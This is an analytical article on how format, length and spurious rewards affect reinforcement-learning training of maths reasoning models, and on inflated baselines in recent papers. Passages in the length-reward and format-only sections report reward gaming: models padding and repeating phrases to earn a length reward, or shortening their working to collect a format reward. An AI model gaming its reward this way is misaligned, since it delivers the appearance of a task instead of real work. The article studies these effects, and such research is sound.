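Punished exploration explains the Qwen results less well, because Qwen followed the format from the start and a penalty that no rollout incurs has no effect on the advantages. The 8,192-token length limit is a likelier cause of the shorter reasoning. A response cut off at the limit usually has no box, so the penalty favours short answers, as a format bonus does. If 5% of long responses hit the limit and get −1, long reasoning has to be more than 5 percentage points more accurate than short reasoning before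 training favours it. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a format penalty that overrides the grade, but weak evidence against a small bonus that doesn't. The researchers recommend keeping answers verifiable while leaving the model enough freedom to explore. In practice, this requires an extractor that can find an answer outside the box.

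### Matching the prompt to the model

How often a base model uses a layout before training depends heavily on the prompt template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions. They tried DeepSeek's template with its tags, a Qwen chat template that asks for a boxed answer, and no template. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text.

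The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with DeepSeek's template. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate without a template, so a suitable prompt could raise its rate the most.

The choice of template also had a large effect on accuracy. These are the average scores of two Qwen maths models on five benchmarks before any reinforcement learning:

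| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do some of the maths, but it got almost nothing right with DeepSeek's template. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions and answers joined as plain text, which would make a bare question more familiar to the model than a dialogue with tags.

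Reinforcement learning can make up for a bad match between a model and its prompt template. With a suitable set of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 40% with any of the three prompts. The paper's reward is 1 for a response that contains the correct final answer, with no separate term for format. However, the choice of questions mattered more when the match was bad. With DeepSeek's template, performance plateaued lower when the model trained on a narrow set of questions, whereas with the Qwen template, the best result came from training on easy grade-school problems.

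This limits how far the success of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* generalises, since its Qwen2.5 models belong to a family that answers questions unusually readily. Results also vary within that family. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used a template much like DeepSeek's and its general-purpose models performed well with it, while the maths model in the table failed completely. The extra instruction about answer tags may have helped, or the general-purpose models may be more flexible.

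The complexity of the layout matters too. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts when training a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model: a long one that required separate sections for an image description, a rationale, numbered steps and a final answer, and a short one that required only think tags and a box. With the long layout, the reward hardly rose and responses stayed at around 380 to 400 tokens. With the short one, the reward rose clearly and responses fell below 100 tokens. The experiment changed the whole prompt, not just the format reward, but it suggests that simplifying a layout can work better than rewarding a complicated one.

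### Teaching the format with examples

Developers can also teach a layout before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on example responses, a step known as a cold start. The model learns to imitate responses that already have the right tags, so it doesn't have to discover the tags by chance.

Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning can lower the accuracy a model eventually reaches. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 such solutions for 100 or 500 steps and then applied reinforcement learning. Both versions started with higher accuracy than the base model without fine-tuning, but they levelled off at lower accuracy and with shorter responses. The effect was stronger after 500 steps. According to GPT-4o's labels, the fine-tuned models also checked intermediate results and worked through alternative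 cases less often.

A second experiment used general instruction data instead of maths, with 512 examples per step. The table gives the scores of the best model found within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning steps | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 70.6% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 69.4% | 48.2% |
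| 20 | 92.6% | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 90.3% | 59.0% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% | 48.8% | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.7% | 52.0% | 34.0% |

About two thirds of the drop in the average occurred within the first 200 steps, and the drop was much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. The first ten steps, or about 5,000 examples, lowered the average by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be noise. A very short cold start might therefore teach a layout without lowering the average much, but the table doesn't include format compliance, so we can't tell from it whether ten steps are enough.

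In the maths experiment, the model learned to imitate the examples' short solutions as well as their layout, which may be why its reasoning stayed short. Zeng and colleagues suggest that examples with long reasoning might preserve more exploration.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek skipped supervised examples for R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. It began training the later R1 model with thousands of examples of conversational thinking because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A check for tags can't detect either of these faults.

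DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the output more readable but slightly reduced performance. The cold start did not replace the format reward, which was still part of the second stage of reinforcement learning. The cold start was meant to make the reasoning readable, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured how accurate a model could become, so the two accounts don't really conflict.

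### A format reward that no response can earn

Sometimes an explicit format reward has no effect because of the surrounding software. This happened with DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models whose chat template supplies the opening think tag. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun noticed that the distilled models didn't seem to learn Open-R1's format, while other Qwen and Llama models learned it almost immediately.

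The missing opening tag was only part of the problem. Applying the chat template to a finished response removed everything up to the closing think tag. Open-R1's check also required answer tags, but these models naturally end with a boxed answer. A response could therefore separate its reasoning from its answer and still fail. lewtun concluded that these models probably don't need a format reward. The team proposed a check that restored the opening tag and no longer required answer tags.

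According to the discussion, the distilled models typically return to the format of the instruction-tuned models they came from without the supplied tag. DeepSeek was therefore already using the prompt to enforce the layout.

If the format reward is a bonus, a faulty check that rejects every response does little damage, because every rollout misses the bonus and correct answers still earn more than wrong ones. With a gate or a penalty that replaces the grade, every rollout gets the same reward whether or not it is correct, and the model learns nothing. Running the check on a few known good responses before training would reveal the fault.

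Another participant in the discussion described a different failure with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. With a warmup over the first tenth of the run, the model learned both the task and the format. Without the warmup, the accuracy reward rose faster but the format reward stayed at 0. Untagged answers may have become dominant before the model had produced enough tagged ones to learn from.

### When the format reward makes a difference

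Some studies from 2026 removed the format reward and kept the rest of the training recipe. One of them, *STVG-R1*, trains Qwen2.5-VL to locate things in videos. Its training curves were nearly identical with and without the format reward. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing ability to use think and answer tags.

*TPRU* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tasks about the order of events and procedures. Performance fell only marginally without the format reward. The researchers still say the reward helps stabilize training, but this ablation compares benchmark results, which don't directly measure stability.

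The effect was larger in *Atlas* (2026), where a model chooses among other models and tools and has to write calls that software can parse. Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 53.3%, and the researchers traced the loss to malformed tool calls. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 10 percentage points, though that is only three of the test's 30 problems.

These results suggest that a format reward is most useful when a model sometimes produces the layout but often doesn't, and when no other part of the reward already enforces the layout. It is more useful still if other software depends on the layout. None of these experiments varied only the model's initial compliance, so the compliance rate at which a format reward becomes worthwhile is unknown.

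A developer can estimate whether a format reward would help by sampling a few hundred responses with the final prompt before training. If nearly all of them follow the layout, the reward will probably add little. If almost none do, the reward will have hardly any correct examples to reinforce, and it would be better to start with a simpler layout, a better-matched prompt or a few supervised steps. If the share is somewhere in between, a small bonus is safer than a penalty that overrides the grade.

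## What happens when only format is rewarded?

A format-only reward does not depend on whether a model's answers are right. In two experiments, training on this reward still raised the benchmark scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, by about 14 to 15 percentage points. In another, a much smaller general-purpose model learned the format perfectly but lost most of its ability to solve grade-school maths problems.

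Under GRPO, a format reward alone can raise or lower accuracy. It favours tagged replies over untagged ones, whether or not they are right, so accuracy can change only if well-formatted rollouts differ from the rest in some other way. For example, if a model's tagged replies are right more often than its untagged ones, rewarding tags also favours right answers. But training will favour skipping the working if that is the easiest way to produce the tags.

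### A maths model trained without answers

Reference answers are expensive to collect, so Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per problem with a limit of 3,072 tokens. One set of runs used 17,000 problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, and another used the 7,500 MATH training problems.

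The format reward was 1 if a response was in the right format and 0 otherwise. This check was stricter than searching for an answer box, because SymPy, a symbolic maths library, also had to accept the content as valid mathematics. A wrong number would pass, but garbled text presumably wouldn't. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a correctness reward and with a reward for format and length.

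The table shows the DeepScaleR runs. The researchers tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Format | 26.7% | 72.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Correctness | 26.7% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 56.8% |

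Training with a format reward alone raised the average score by 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 for a correctness reward. The two trained models differed by 10 of the 500 problems on MATH-500, and both solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. When the training problems came from MATH, the average score was 50.8% with the format reward and 52.1% with the correctness reward.

The two accuracy curves coincided for about 15 steps, during which more than 85% of the total improvement occurred. From then on, the format-only model barely improved, even after 100 steps. Xin and colleagues explain that a correct format is necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient.

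Training should also stall under GRPO because it calculates each rollout's advantage relative to its group, so a format reward provides no learning signal once every rollout earns it. On MATH-500, format compliance rose from 87.3% to 96.3%. If compliance in training was similar and didn't vary between problems, about 66% of the groups of eight would have mixed well-formatted and badly formatted rollouts at the start, but only 26% at the end.

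Xin and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem, and the format-only reward looks less competitive there than under greedy decoding. The last column below is accuracy divided by format compliance, on the assumption that no badly formatted response counted as correct.

| Training | Well formatted | Correct | Correct among the well formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
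| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning on its own well-formatted responses | 95.0% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

Here the format reward raised overall accuracy by 8.4 points and the correctness reward raised it by 12.3. But among well-formatted responses, the format reward raised accuracy by about 2 points and the correctness reward by 7. Much of the format reward's gain may therefore come from the scoring program being able to read more answers. The 2 points could be an underestimate if the responses that were badly formatted before training were mostly to hard problems, because responses to those problems now count among the well-formatted ones.

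Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted responses worked about as well as the format reward. The researchers sampled responses throughout training, discarded those in the wrong format and trained the model to imitate the rest. This method uses no advantage estimates or clipping, so the improvement doesn't depend on the details of GRPO. Fine-tuning on ready-made worked solutions lowered accuracy, much as it limited the models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

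The researchers also measured pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 responses is correct. On MATH-500, it was 94.0% before training, 94.0% after format training and 94.4% after correctness training. They conclude that none of the rewards gave the model new knowledge and that training only improved how it used what it already knew. The MATH-500 result fits this, though a score of 94% has little room to rise. On AIME 2024, pass@64 rose from 63.3% to 66.7% after format training and to 73.3% after correctness training, but these gains are only one and three problems.

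### Adding a reward for length

To get past the stall, Xin and colleagues added a length reward. If *x* is the response's length as a share of the maximum, and *p* is the preferred share, the reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

With the default *p* of 0.5, a response at a quarter of the length limit gets a length reward of 0.75, one at half the limit gets 1, one at three quarters gets 0.5, and one at the limit gets −1. A well-formatted response receives this on top of its format reward of 1. A badly formatted response can't get more than 0 in total, whatever its length.

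The length reward keeps training going after the model has learned the format, because well-formatted responses still differ in length and their advantages don't all fall to zero. The model's responses first became shorter, as they did with the other rewards, and then longer between steps 30 and 100. In the final stages, length grew by 14.0% while accuracy improved by 10.5%. Responses to hard problems also contained more words such as "wait" and "check".

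The researchers report that this reward can beat training on true answers, with an average of 56.8% against 53.0%, but the evidence is thin because two AIME problems account for more than half of the difference. When the training problems came from MATH, the averages were 55.7% and 52.1%. The whole advantage there came from AIME, where the model trained on format and length solved 12 problems and the model trained on true answers solved 8. The two models tied on MATH-500, and the one trained on format and length did slightly worse on AMC.

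Padding also earns a length reward. To check for this, Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated passage as a share of each response. The share was high at first, partly because the untrained model sometimes wrote one answer box after another, but it fell within 15 steps and stayed low. Still, some responses to hard problems kept switching approaches and repeating phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may exploit the length reward this way.

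The penalty for long responses seems important. When the researchers tried another group's reward, which combined correctness with a bonus that kept rising with length, 52.9% of responses had hit the length limit by step 54 and accuracy suffered.

### Rewarding any box with something in it

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with an even simpler format reward. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained at least one non-empty answer box, whatever was in it. The model's standard system prompt already asked for a box. They trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

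The researchers compared the format-only reward with four others. The first used true labels. The second used majority votes, treating the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model as correct. The third rewarded only answers that matched a majority vote known to be wrong. The fourth randomly gave each response 1 or 0 with equal probability. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

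| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 points |
| Majority votes | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 points |
| Wrong labels | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 points |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 points |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 points |

The headline results are the gains after 300 steps, when the format reward did worst, behind even a coin-flip reward. After 150 steps, the format-trained model scored 71.4%, close to the 72.6% that Xin and colleagues reported after a shorter run, so the two studies agree more closely than their headline results do. Format training produced most of the possible gain early, then lost part of it.

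The size of that loss is uncertain because the 150-step figures come from single checkpoints, while the 300-step figures are averages over ten steps. The paper doesn't explain the decline. One possibility is that once nearly every response has a box, the format reward mainly penalizes rare failures, such as responses that run out of tokens, which pushes the model towards shorter working.

The results didn't carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and improved substantially only with true labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and improved only with rewards that contained information about the right answer. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% and improved with every reward except the random one.

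### A small model that lost its accuracy

Format-only training went badly in a small public experiment from 2026, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from the grade-school maths dataset GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer between answer tags. The model generated eight rollouts of at most 512 tokens for each problem, and every 20 steps it sampled answers to 50 evaluation problems.

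The experiment compared a format reward, an accuracy reward and a weighted sum of the two. The accuracy reward accepted the right number anywhere in the response. The accuracy in the table is based only on the last number in the response, whether or not it is in tags.

| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100.0% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
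| Accuracy only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

When only format was rewarded, compliance had reached 96.8% after 20 steps and accuracy had fallen to 6.0%. Each reward had only one run, so another random seed could give different results. The one-point difference in final accuracy between the second and third rows is too small to be meaningful on 50 problems, but the fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is much harder to attribute to noise.

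The short-answer inequality may explain why accuracy fell. With no accuracy reward, short responses earn more on average whenever long ones sometimes run out of tokens, however much the extra reasoning would improve accuracy. Some responses in this run probably hit the 512-token limit, but this is conjecture because the published results don't include response lengths.

The accuracy-only run had the opposite problem. Tags earned no reward, and the model stopped using them. The weighted sum avoided both failures. It gives a correct untagged answer 0.7 and a wrong tagged answer 0.3, so correctness takes priority, but tags still add to the reward. Final accuracy was about the same as with the accuracy reward alone, while format compliance more than doubled.

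### Did the box bring out a dormant skill?

Xin and colleagues compare the base model to an excellent student who knows the material but presents it badly in the exam. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 94% of MATH-500 given 64 attempts, which is good evidence that it had the knowledge. Xin and colleagues also say their method works only for a model with strong latent ability, which fits the poor results with OLMo and Llama.

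It is less clear that the box itself brings out better reasoning. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the grader could mark a right answer wrong if its box was missing or malformed, so better formatting could raise the model's score without any improvement in its maths. The small model couldn't gain this way because the last-number rule could find its answers without tags. This explains why its score didn't rise, but the collapse remains unexplained.

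More readable answers don't fully explain the maths model's gain either. Shao and colleagues tested the model with several prompts before any training. With the standard prompt, the scoring program could read 78.9% of the responses, and accuracy was 49.4%. With meaningless Latin placeholder text as the prompt, it could read 84.1%, and accuracy was 68.8%. Accuracy rose by 19 points, while the share of readable answers rose by only 5. The score with the standard prompt was evidently a poor measure of the model's ability, and a change unrelated to boxes could raise it.

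### Solving problems in code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might be strengthening, and found one in the model's use of Python. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way of running it. It wrote a program and then wrote what it predicted the output would be. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. (The paper also gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

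After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of responses contained code. The model had switched from prose to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on these rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. That is 83 more correct answers, about three quarters of the total gain of 110.

This doesn't prove that the code caused the gain, because the failed prose responses may also have been the ones without a box. The researchers therefore tried to increase and decrease the amount of code directly:

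- They made each response begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.
- They rewarded responses only for containing the word "python". More than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code within 20 steps, and its accuracy rose.
- They gave the format reward only to responses that did not contain the word "python". Format training then no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

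These experiments establish that writing code helps this particular model. The Python ban also suggests that the gain from the format reward depended on code, but the ban penalised the model's most common and most accurate way of working, and that harm could have hidden a benefit from rewarding boxed answers. Training with true labels still improved the model under the same ban, so it could learn without code when the reward contained information about the answer.

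The ban on Python had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo2. This model used code in 98.0% of its responses and was right less often when it did. The ordinary format reward lowered its accuracy, while the version that excluded Python raised it by 8.9 points. Models therefore differ in which habits a format reward strengthens and in whether those habits help.

Why a reward for boxes increases the use of code is still conjecture, but repetition may be the link. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen's responses with code were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves, and a response that gets stuck may never reach its box. When they rewarded the model only for not repeating any string more than ten times, its accuracy also rose. The stacked boxes that Xin and colleagues saw early in training also support this explanation.

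### Random rewards and the clipping rule

Gains from random rewards are harder to explain than gains from format rewards because random rewards contain no information about the response. A rollout's advantage is zero on average, so the updates should cancel out over time. The February 2026 version of Shao and colleagues' paper attributes the gain to a bias created by GRPO's clipping rule, which it calls clipping bias.

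In this setup, an update gains nothing from raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, that limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit of 0.024 almost immediately. Common choices therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. If a model's most common approach happens to work well, as writing code does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rises even though the reward is noise.

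When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards produced no reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance. With clipping, the gain was about 21 points.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that the effect comes from the choice of training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards under four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the direction that improves the average reward. It changed considerably with GRPO and PPO, which both use clipping. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another.

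They then ran a test without language models, using a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a basic policy-gradient method did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim of a bias towards existing habits. However, the seed that got worse is evidence that random rewards don't reliably produce a 21-point gain.

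Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping can't explain the gain. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their model often improved with clipping turned off and could get worse with it turned on, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found.

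The calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because it compares the typical size of the two parts. Under random rewards, the larger part points in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, so a small bias that always points the same way can still add up over hundreds of steps. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against the explanation.

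Chen and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models benefit more, because mislabeling from random rewards does less damage when most of a model's rollouts are already right. Over six runs, random rewards raised a distilled Llama model from 66% to 74% on MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64% to 70%, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, still treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models.

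Format training doesn't need a clipping bias, because the format reward gives a real signal until every rollout contains a boxed answer. The fine-tuning experiment by Xin and colleagues supports this, since it reached 71.3% without any clipping. A random reward keeps producing differences between rollouts, which may be why the random run kept improving after step 150 while the format run didn't.

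### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench compiled after the release of the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

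This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization produced the gains from spurious rewards. To test the second claim, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and deteriorated quickly with inverted ones. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain.

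The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than strong maths skills. But the new problems also differ in kind from those in MATH-500, because they require exact calculation with many decimals, and a habit that helps with algebra or geometry may be useless there. Chen and colleagues' distilled Llama doesn't settle the question either, because they acknowledge that its base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

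Wu and colleagues didn't test a format-only reward, so their experiment doesn't show how much contamination contributed to the gain from boxes. The closest evidence comes from AIME 2025, which was released after all the models that Shao and colleagues trained. On AIME 2024, the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 15.3 for true labels. On AIME 2025, the rewards other than true labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes, since each test has only 30 questions and the 2025 problems may be less familiar in style.

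The practical advice doesn't depend on which explanation is right. In a summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference, the researchers recommend testing a new training method on several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. A format-only run is a particularly useful control for a method tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the new method gains 15 points on MATH-500 and a reward for non-empty boxes gains nearly as much, the improvement is little evidence that the method taught the model any maths.

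## How much of a measured gain is only better-formatted answers?

A benchmark score depends both on a model's answers and on the program that reads them. Let *R* be the share of responses in which the answer extractor finds an answer, and *C* the accuracy among those responses. If unreadable responses count as wrong, as they usually do, then

$$\text{score} = R \times C$$

Suppose an untrained model gives a readable answer to 60% of the questions, and 80% of these answers are right, so it scores 48%. If training raises the readable share to 98% and accuracy among readable answers stays at 80%, the score rises to about 78%, a gain of 30 points with no improvement in maths.

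The same identity splits any gain into two parts:

$$\Delta\text{score} = C_{\text{before}}\,\Delta R + R_{\text{after}}\,\Delta C$$

The Δ*R* term is the gain from more answers being readable, and the Δ*C* term is the gain from higher accuracy among readable answers. The table applies this split to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500. It counts a response as readable if Xin and colleagues classed it as well formatted.

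| Change | Readable | Correct among the readable | Gain in score | Part from readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reward (Xin and colleagues) | 87.3% → 96.3% | 70.7% → 72.8% | 8.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Correctness reward (Xin and colleagues) | 87.3% → 95.0% | 70.7% → 77.9% | 12.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Placeholder prompt, no training (Shao and colleagues) | 78.9% → 84.1% | 62.6% → 81.8% | 19.4 points | 3.3 points |

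By this accounting, readability explains about three quarters of the gain from the format reward but only a sixth of the gain from the meaningless prompt.

The split is arithmetic and does not show what caused a gain, because readable answers are not a random sample. Suppose that in the first example the newly readable answers are right only half the time, perhaps because they belong to harder questions. The score then rises to 67%, but accuracy among readable answers falls from 80% to 68%. Under the formula, the model appears to have got worse at maths, although only the formatting of its answers has changed.

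An unreadable response may also contain no answer, for example because the model got stuck in a loop. Training that fixes this changes more than the formatting, but the gain still counts as improved readability under the formula.

### One untrained model, many baselines

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated many open reasoning models with the same software. Its MATH-500 score for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about 15 points higher than the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. Other published scores for this model vary just as widely.

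| Evaluation | Untrained score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 49.4% | Qwen's default prompt |
| Xin and colleagues | 50.8% | Greedy decoding |
| Xin and colleagues | 61.7% | Average of 64 sampled responses per problem |
| Zeng and colleagues | 63.6% | Greedy decoding, request for a box in the user's message |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% | Tuned decoding settings, average of three seeds |
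| Shao and colleagues | 68.8% | Latin placeholder text as the prompt |

The score with placeholder text shows that the prompt alone could produce the whole gap. Qwen's default system message already includes the instruction to box the answer, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the low baseline. Zeng and colleagues put that instruction in the user's message, after a generic system message, which may work better for this model.

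The measured gain also depends on the decoding method. Xin and colleagues' untrained model scored 11 points higher with sampling than with greedy decoding, while their trained models' scores hardly changed. The format reward's gain on MATH-500 was therefore 21.8 points with greedy decoding and 8.4 with sampling. The untrained model may get stuck in loops more often with greedy decoding, but this can't be the whole explanation because the 63.6% baseline also comes from greedy decoding.

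Failed answer extraction may account for another part of the gain. If the responses that Shao and colleagues' program couldn't parse were correct as often as the ones it could, perfect extraction would raise the baseline from 49.4% to 62.6%. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the unparsed responses may not have contained an answer.

These evaluations differ in several ways, so no single cause of the gap has been established, but its size is reason for caution. The gap between 49.4% and 63.6% is 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.8-point gain that *Spurious Rewards* attributes to a format reward. After 300 steps of format training, the model scored 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% that *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports for the untrained model.

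Some trained scores remain above every baseline in the table. The model scored 78.5% after training with true labels, comfortably above the baselines. After training with random rewards it scored 70.8%, only two points above its score with the placeholder prompt and no training.

### The critique of seven papers

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers with scores from Qwen's own releases and from *A Sober Look*. They found that most of the papers' baselines were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better evaluation. They suspected that the causes were poor answer parsing, unsuitable prompts and sampling temperatures, and tight token limits.

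The online publication Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the alleged problem in each paper:

- *Spurious Rewards* used a baseline far below the model's actual performance (49.4% against 64.3%).
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* used an unsuitable temperature and different evaluation procedures before and after training. It reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.
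- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* required a GSM8K answer format that the untrained model couldn't follow. With boxed answers, the untrained model beat the trained one.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested the untrained model without worked examples and in a poor output format. The trained model didn't beat the official score for the untrained model with examples.
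- *VeriFree* used a temperature of 0, against the advice in Qwen3's documentation.
- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* set the temperature too low.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reported untrained scores well below those seen elsewhere, possibly because of its temperature or prompt.

Only some of these complaints concern the format of the answer. Whether the complaints about low temperatures are valid depends on the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy for nine reasoning models. But Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model that lost its accuracy under a format-only reward, scored about 44% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 26.5% with sampling.

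*A Sober Look* reports an independent baseline of 51.7% (standard deviation 5.5 points) for the one-example paper. This reduces the apparent gain from about 38 points to 22, which is still large.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to an untrained one with them. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat an alternative that requires no training. This is a reasonable standard for a claim about new abilities.

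A more serious problem with the critique is that it corrects the baseline's score but not the trained model's. A better evaluation might raise both scores by 15 points and leave the gain unchanged. Checking this requires evaluating both models in the same way, which requires the trained weights or at least the responses. The essay therefore recommends that researchers publish both the weights and the responses.

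*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues), is the closest thing to a reply from the criticised authors. The team agrees that prompt sensitivity makes baselines from different papers hard to compare, but says its own results hold across several prompts. Its 2026 conference abstract still gives the original gains, though their size depends on the baseline even if the pattern holds across prompts.

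### Evaluating both models in the same way

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated released trained models and their base models. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the base model, so gains of 12 to 15 points remain when the models are evaluated the same way. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

On AIME 2025, the same three models scored between 0.9 points below and 2.0 points above the base model. The researchers interpret the lack of gains as overfitting. The test has only 30 questions and the standard deviations were about 3 points, so it could also have missed a small real gain.

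Their controls show that other factors can easily produce a difference of this size. Scores varied across random seeds with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024. Changing the computer cluster moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. Changing the evaluation software made no difference to one model's score and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks and using an extractor that recognises equivalent expressions.

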